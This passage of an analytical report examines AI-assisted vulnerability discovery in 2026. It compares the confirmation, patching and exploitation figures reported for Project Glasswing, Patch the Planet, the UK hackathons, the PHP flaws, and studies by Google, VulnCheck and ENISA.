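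Organisations fix vulnerabilities much faster when they find them in their own code. In the spring, Anthropic's business customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference in speed to these companies repairing their own software, so they did not have to wait for volunteers.

### Patch the Planet

On 22 June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a part of Daybreak that serves open-source maintainers. OpenAI promised in its launch post, *Patch the Planet* (2026), that security engineers would review findings before maintainers saw them. According to Trail of Bits, each project that joins gets a week of an engineer's time, and the engineer writes fixes as well as reports.

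The first week covered 19 projects. thenote.app's *Introducing Patch the Planet*, a summary of Trail of Bits' own post, reports hundreds of bugs, 51 filed issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes). Maintainers had already accepted 37 patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that these included new tests and security tools as well as repairs, so the 37 patches do not represent 37 vulnerabilities.

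The same is probably true of the 458 patches, out of 661, that maintainers had accepted by late October. A patch can repair several flaws or only add a test. There are no public totals for the flaws that the models flagged, the ones that engineers rejected, or the vulnerabilities that the accepted patches repaired.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs as many as 70% of websites, by some estimates. On 21 October its maintainers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take control of a website's software remotely. Many sites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the case "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory".

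OpenAI and the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language's development, give different accounts of who found two flaws in PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* post of 21 October says that the security firm Calif found one critical flaw with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another security firm, Wiz, independently discovered and reported both flaws. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) gives the Foundation's version, in which Calif's researchers found both flaws in August, and OpenAI, Wiz and another organisation later verified them.

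The difference matters because two independent discoveries within about two months would suggest that attackers with similar tools could have found the flaws too. If Wiz only verified Calif's work, the case is weaker evidence of that. OpenAI's version is probably right about Wiz, since OpenAI had little reason to share credit for its own programme's best-known result. Both accounts could also be true, if Wiz found the flaws itself and then helped check Calif's report.

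The bug may have been known before the models found it. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* describes a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers until AI-assisted researchers turned it into a working attack in two weeks. If so, the researchers' contribution was to show that a known bug was dangerous. Models have often been poor at judging whether bugs in curl are dangerous, so the PHP case is a useful counterexample, although skilled people were guiding the model.

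PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. OpenAI, Wiz, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and others helped with research, technical support and preparing protections in advance. OpenAI says the whole effort took two months, about four times the two weeks in the headline. If the discovery was in August, the release came between 51 and 81 days later, within the usual 90-day limit even though so much of the web depends on PHP.

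The PHP case would add two to a total of findings, as would two minor mistakes in a program that hardly anyone uses. Yet it may well have done more for security than most of the 458 accepted patches combined.

### The UK government's hackathons

In spring 2026 the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly meetings at which teams from nine government organisations used AI to search government code for flaws. Specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, worked with them. The organisers' account, *When AI Leaves the Lab*, reports 407 findings and a £13,000 bill for a month's tokens.

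That is about £32 per finding, excluding salaries. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*, converts the bill to $17,467. That sum would buy between 1.7 and 17.5 billion tokens at the illustrative prices of $10 and $1 per million applied earlier to NATO's usage. On that estimate, NATO used at least 17 times as many tokens in its busiest month.

The teams searched only code that the government had already published. This made it easy to share the code with AI companies, but the 407 findings are weak evidence about private systems, which the organisers plan to include in a second phase. The organisers did not list the models the teams used. They mention Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent progress, and one department wrote reusable instructions for Claude. The organisers thought that the choice of model mattered less than the design of the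 system around it, and that many leading and near-leading models were about equally good at scanning code.

Each team chose its own way to check its findings. One ran every project through six AI agents in turn, each challenging the previous agent's conclusions. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line and dealt with the false alarms. Another team started with conventional scanning programs, whose results are repeatable but often shallow, then had models investigate the leads and work out whether several small weaknesses could combine into a serious one.

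The organisers did not publish how many suspected flaws the teams rejected before arriving at 407, so there is no confirmation rate for the hackathons. Departments already knew about some of the 407 vulnerabilities and had other protections in place.

The departments repaired every critical weakness and the high-risk issues that they considered exploitable. They found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. Muncaster opens by writing that the government "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities", which is more than the official account supports. That account would still be accurate if, for example, only 30 of the findings were critical or high-risk, and the departments fixed those 30 and left the other 377 for later.

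### The stages side by side

A dash in the table marks a stage with no public number. The Glasswing column covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source software.

| Stage | Project Glasswing, to 2 November | Patch the Planet | UK hackathons | EU review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 37,966 | Hundreds in the first week | At least 407 | At least 88 |
| Checked by people | 6,376 | – | – | 88 |
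| Judged real | 6,009 | – | – | 84 |
| Who judged | Outside firms | Security engineers | Government teams | Maintainers |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 51 issues and 64 pull requests in the first week | – | At least 88 |
| Fixed | 629 | 458 accepted patches by late October | All critical ones, no total | – |

Only Glasswing and the EU review have confirmation rates, and the two rates are almost the same. Glasswing's 94.2% is well inside the 88.9% to 98.2% range that chance alone would allow for the EU's 84 out of 88. But Anthropic's firms judged findings before maintainers saw them, while the EU's maintainers judged only what two agencies had chosen to send. A firm can also count a bug as real when the maintainer thinks it isn't worth fixing.

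The fairest comparison would use maintainers' verdicts on the 1,862 reports the firms had already checked. Anthropic publishes how many reports maintainers responded to, but not how many they agreed with. The curl team's verdicts on 45 of Anthropic's findings are closer to the EU measure, though they cover only one project. Curl's rejections are weak evidence against the 94.2% figure, though VulnCheck cites them as a reason to doubt it. Those findings came from OSS-Scanner without review, and most of those curl rejected as vulnerabilities were still real bugs.

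Neither rate can be extended to the unreviewed findings. Anthropic gives priority to findings of high and critical severity, so the reviewed group isn't a random sample. The share of real flaws among all of Glasswing's candidates could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 31,590 unreviewed candidates are real, to 99%, if all of them are.

It is safer to compare Glasswing's rate with its own earlier values. According to VulnCheck, the rate was 90.8% when the dashboard opened in May, 91.4% in September and 94.2% in November. The rise could come from better models or from better filtering of the findings before they reached the firms.

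Maintainers accepted 69% of Patch the Planet's patches, but this is not a confirmation rate, because a maintainer may turn down a clumsy patch for a real flaw and write a better one. It is also hard to compare with Glasswing's 12%, which is a share of reports that mostly hadn't been checked by anyone outside Anthropic. Cornelißen's own small search reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of those findings, which he credits to the checking he does before each report. He sent about eight reports per project and Glasswing sent about 7.5, so the number of reports each search sent to a project doesn't explain the gap. The projects in Glasswing are probably more prominent, though, and their maintainers may be receiving many more reports from other people.

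### What company and government totals count

One reason companies' totals differ is that they use different units. Saini reports that Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, recorded 18,016 "vulnerability instances" among its customers in one quarter. These came from 886 distinct CVEs, so each flaw was counted about 20 times on average. Counting instances makes sense for a company that has to update every copy, but it would be a poor measure of how many flaws were discovered.

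Totals from different companies also overlap. Chainguard runs a clearing house where members submit unpublished flaws, many of them found through Glasswing or Daybreak. Three weeks after opening it, Chainguard reported processing more than 40,000 vulnerabilities. The same flaw could appear in that number, in a member's own total and in the total of the company whose model found it, so adding the totals would count it three times.

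Saini also writes that no vendor publishes the share of its findings that end in a fix to the original open-source project. Anthropic's dashboard comes close, with 629 fixes from 37,966 candidates, or 1.7%. This measure is harsh because maintainers never received most of the candidates, but it lets outsiders see where findings accumulate.

A company that sells models has a reason to count findings at the earliest stage, when the numbers are largest. Government teams searching their own code have less use for a large total, because every finding is a weakness in a service they are responsible for. Like NATO, they also have a reason to withhold details. The UK published a total and a promise about the critical flaws, while ENISA and CERT-EU published verdicts without a count of fixes. Neither total is comparable with 37,966, which includes reports of suspected flaws that no person has yet read.

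## Disclosure, exploitation and patching in 2026

Searches as large as Project Glasswing should show up in the public CVE catalogue. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers disclosures and known attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. According to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the group, which tracks attackers for Google, counted 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August.

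By mid-2026, the number of CVEs was running more than 46% above the forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams. AI is probably not the only cause. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the rise to changes in reporting as well as AI-assisted discovery. For example, a company that starts giving CVE numbers to flaws it used to fix quietly will raise the total without finding anything new.

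The number of serious flaws published for major products also rose, which is harder to explain by changes in reporting. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, counted only CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux, which excludes most unreliable entries, such as the invented SQLite flaws. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the monthly record for these organisations was about 490 CVEs of high or critical severity. They published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI cautions that people also became more interested in looking for bugs, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise within four months.

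### Remote code execution in Google's AI-found flaws

Half of the flaws that Google identified as likely AI discoveries let an attacker run their own code remotely on someone else's machine (remote code execution), compared with 26% of other flaws. CVE records have no standard tag for AI discovery, so Google had to infer which flaws AI had found. Neither Markovic nor Greig (2026), who covered the study for the news site The Record, reports how Google did this or how many flaws it identified.

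Selective reporting could explain much of the gap. Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their AI agents, often at infrastructure and the boundaries that protect sensitive privileges. People may also be more likely to credit AI publicly when a flaw is dramatic. Cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE.

Suppose Google had identified 1,000 AI-found flaws, 500 of which allowed remote code execution, and had missed another 2,000, 400 of which did. The true share would be 900 of 3,000, or 30%. Any missed flaws that got a CVE would also have been in the comparison group, so the 26% would be slightly wrong too.

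Google's risk ratings suggest a smaller difference. Google rated 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk and 58% medium, compared with 69% low and 28% medium for the others. That leaves about 3% of each group above medium.

### VulnCheck's 14 exploited flaws out of 1,061

Garrity (2026) reported in July, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, that attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a dataset from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, then looked for matches in VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CyberScoop (2026) dates all 1,061 to the first six months of 2026.

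Garrity compares the 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all vulnerabilities and finds no sign that AI-found flaws are more likely to be exploited. But the two rates measure different things. VulnCheck calculated the 1.4% by dividing the 495 flaws it added to its catalogue in the half-year by the number of CVEs published in the same period, and many of the 495 had been published earlier. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the report, 148 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw evidence of exploitation.

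A fairer comparison is between the AI-found flaws and other new ones. VulnCheck's breakdown implies that attackers exploited between 190 and 350 of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in the half-year, or about 0.5% to 1%. They may have exploited AI-found flaws a little more often, but it is hard to tell from only 14 cases. The Wilson method used above for the EU review gives a range of 0.8% to 2.2% for the AI-found flaws.

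Garrity counted 126 Glasswing findings with published CVEs and only one that attackers had exploited. Early fixes could be one reason the rate is low. If a maintainer repairs a flaw before publishing it and most users update promptly, attackers have little to gain from exploiting it.

Another possible reason is delay. For flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue in the first half of 2026, the median time from publication to evidence of exploitation was 80 days. A flaw published in June had been public for a month or less when the half-year ended. Cisco Talos (2026), the network equipment maker's security research arm, found at mid-year that 46% of the exploited CVEs it was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier. Some of the other 1,047 AI-found flaws will probably be added to the 14 known to have been exploited.

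Detection is also poor. VulnCheck runs "canaries", real vulnerable machines used to observe attacks, which recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495 exploited flaws. Google knew of 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, or 0.23% of those disclosed, far fewer than VulnCheck found in six months. In its review of 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that its count might not include every zero-day, a flaw exploited before a fix is public. Attacks on only a few targets, such as a spy agency's use of a flaw against three embassies, may go unnoticed for years.

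### ENISA's 45% of IT service providers

According to ENISA's November report, 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems. These providers run systems for other organisations, so one slow provider can leave many customers exposed. Zorz notes that the figure comes from a separate ENISA survey, not from the report's national cybersecurity index.

Judging by its questions, the survey was probably ENISA's *NIS Investments 2025* (2025), which covers the same topics as the results Zorz describes, including patching times, security assessments and preparedness. The ENISA survey collected answers from 1,080 professionals representing organisations in critical sectors across the EU. Large enterprises made up 83% of the sample, and small and medium-sized ones 17%.

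Only some of the 1,080 respondents worked for IT service providers, so the 45% is less precise than a figure based on the full sample would be. For example, if 27 of 60 such respondents reported taking more than three months, the Wilson range would be about 33% to 58%.

In a companion document, Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite (2025) report that ENISA asked for the "average time to patch critical vulnerabilities" on an organisation's critical assets. This average can be long even when most machines are patched quickly. A provider that patched three-quarters of its machines after a week and the rest after a year would have an average of about 97 days. The question also covers operational technology, such as the computers that control factory equipment, which organisations often can't stop for an update.

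If this is the right survey, the answers date from 2025, before Mythos Preview and the surge in CVEs. The 45% figure would then describe how slowly providers patched when they had fewer flaws to fix. They may patch faster now, or the extra work may have slowed them down.

ENISA (2026) reported in May that public administrations, like IT companies, often take over three months to patch vulnerabilities, although most identify them in near-real time or through scheduled checks. Around half of the cloud and data centre providers it surveyed said they only record risks, without systematically prioritising or treating them. Telling such organisations about more flaws would mostly lengthen their lists of recorded risks.

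### Moving resources from discovery to repair

ENISA's July paper on frontier AI includes a point from its stakeholders that resources need to move from finding vulnerabilities to prioritising and fixing them. In its own analysis, ENISA also calls rapid triage (sorting reports by urgency) and repair a more critical bottleneck than discovery, because AI has made flaws easier to find while many organisations can't fix them any faster.

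One industry representative told ENISA that their organisation had about 80 CVEs in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. Once it used frontier AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. That may have been a short burst, but one day at that rate would bring about as much work as the entire first quarter of 2026.

Better prioritisation could remove much of this work. ENISA recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. Cisco Talos counted roughly 3,700 CVEs with a severity score of 9 or more, of which 95% had an estimated probability below 5%. Only 32 had a probability of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already on the US government's list of exploited flaws. An organisation that started with the 32 would deal with the most likely attacks first by patching less than 1% of these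 flaws. It couldn't ignore the rest, because the estimates can be wrong and, as ENISA points out, attackers can combine several low-risk flaws into a serious attack.

Many organisations require a committee to approve each change to an important system, and ENISA doubts that these committees can act quickly enough against automated attacks. Automatic patching would avoid the delay, but a bad update could take down a hospital's or power company's systems.

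ENISA was still looking for flaws itself when it published the joint review in November. This is consistent with the July paper if the agency also assigns enough staff to check findings and help maintainers fix them.

### Who gains from faster discovery

Garrity believes that, for now, giving defenders access to advanced models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His best evidence is that early exploitation has barely grown. Attackers exploited roughly 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about as many as in the comparable periods of 2024 (196) and 2025 (194), even though the number of new CVEs was 45% higher than in the previous six months. VulnCheck sells data that helps customers decide which flaws to fix first, so it benefits from a finding that few flaws matter, but the count is still useful.

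There is also a good argument that defenders will benefit in the long term. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026), who runs Google's security products business, expects developers to build these capabilities into the way they write software, which would make code harder to exploit than ever. Before that, deSouza expects a dangerous period in which attackers can use similar models on software that nobody has hardened yet.

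Google's study gives more support to the view that attackers are gaining. The table shows Google's counts, converted from annual and eight-month totals to monthly averages, beside VulnCheck's.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws per month (Google) | 10.6 | 17.6, January to August |
| Exploited flaws rated high risk, per month (Google) | 2.3 | 9.4, January to August |
| Zero-days per month (Google) | 8 | 11 |
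| Median days from CVE to evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck) | 120 | 80, January to June |
| Share of exploited flaws used by the day of publication (VulnCheck) | 28.9% | 23.4%, January to June |

Google's researchers attribute most of the growth to n-days, flaws that attackers exploit after a fix or description is public. They think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements, which reveal where a flaw was. If Google's totals and zero-day averages cover the same flaws, n-days account for about four of the seven extra exploited flaws per month and zero-days for the other three, so attackers are also exploiting more unpatched flaws. In a separate report, Google described the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI, and said its discovery of the exploit may have prevented a wide-scale attack.

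Markovic describes a case that fits both views. An AI agent from Hacktron found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and six groups were doing so within a week. The discovery helped customers who updated in the first three days, but it exposed those who took three months to attackers who might never have found the flaw themselves.

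Google's and VulnCheck's findings may differ partly because their data cover different periods. VulnCheck's data end in June, while Google's include July and August, when monthly CVEs passed 10,000. The two also track different attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for 163 of VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws. A rise in attacks on other products could therefore be much more obvious in Google's data than in VulnCheck's.

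ENISA also judged in its May report that AI had so far helped attackers sooner than defenders, according to it-daily. But its examples included more convincing scam messages as well as faster exploitation of flaws. Such scams don't depend on how quickly anyone finds vulnerabilities, which weakens the judgement as evidence about discovery.

The speed of patching could decide whether attackers or defenders gain. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 organisations run a program with 100 hidden flaws. If defenders never looked for them, attackers might find two and could use both against every organisation, which makes 2,000 opportunities. Suppose defenders instead find and publish all 100, and attackers learn to exploit five of them from the patches. If 450 organisations still haven't updated, attackers have 2,250 opportunities, slightly more than if defenders had never looked. If only 200 haven't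 updated, attackers have 1,000, which is half as many. The example shows why ENISA's patching survey matters as much as a count of discoveries.

### Data that would distinguish the two readings

The most useful dataset would give four dates for each flaw: when a defender found it, when the fix came out, when attackers first used it, and when most users had installed the fix. If defenders are gaining, attackers should exploit fewer zero-days in programs that defenders have searched thoroughly than in similar programs they haven't. Attacks soon after a patch's release should become more common if attackers are gaining, mostly against organisations that update slowly. Both could happen at once, so overall totals can't separate these effects.

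Researchers would also need to know how often attackers already knew about the flaws that defenders found. Security companies could search old network records for signs of attacks that predate disclosure, as CERT Polska did when it traced the RouterOS attacks back to 2 September. If attackers had already been using many of the flaws, finding and fixing them would have removed a real danger, but if they had used almost none, publication may have created much of the danger.

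A standard tag for AI discovery in CVE records would make Google's and VulnCheck's comparisons much more reliable. Researchers could then match AI-found flaws with others of similar severity in the same kind of product and follow both groups for a year, which would deal with much of the delay and selective reporting. ENISA could repeat its patching question now that there are more flaws to fix. It could ask what share of its systems an organisation patches within a week, a month and three months, instead of asking for an average.

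Data on exploitation may soon improve because, since 11 September 2026, manufacturers selling products with digital elements in the EU have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The reports won't cover attacks that manufacturers don't know about, but they could include some that no security company has seen.
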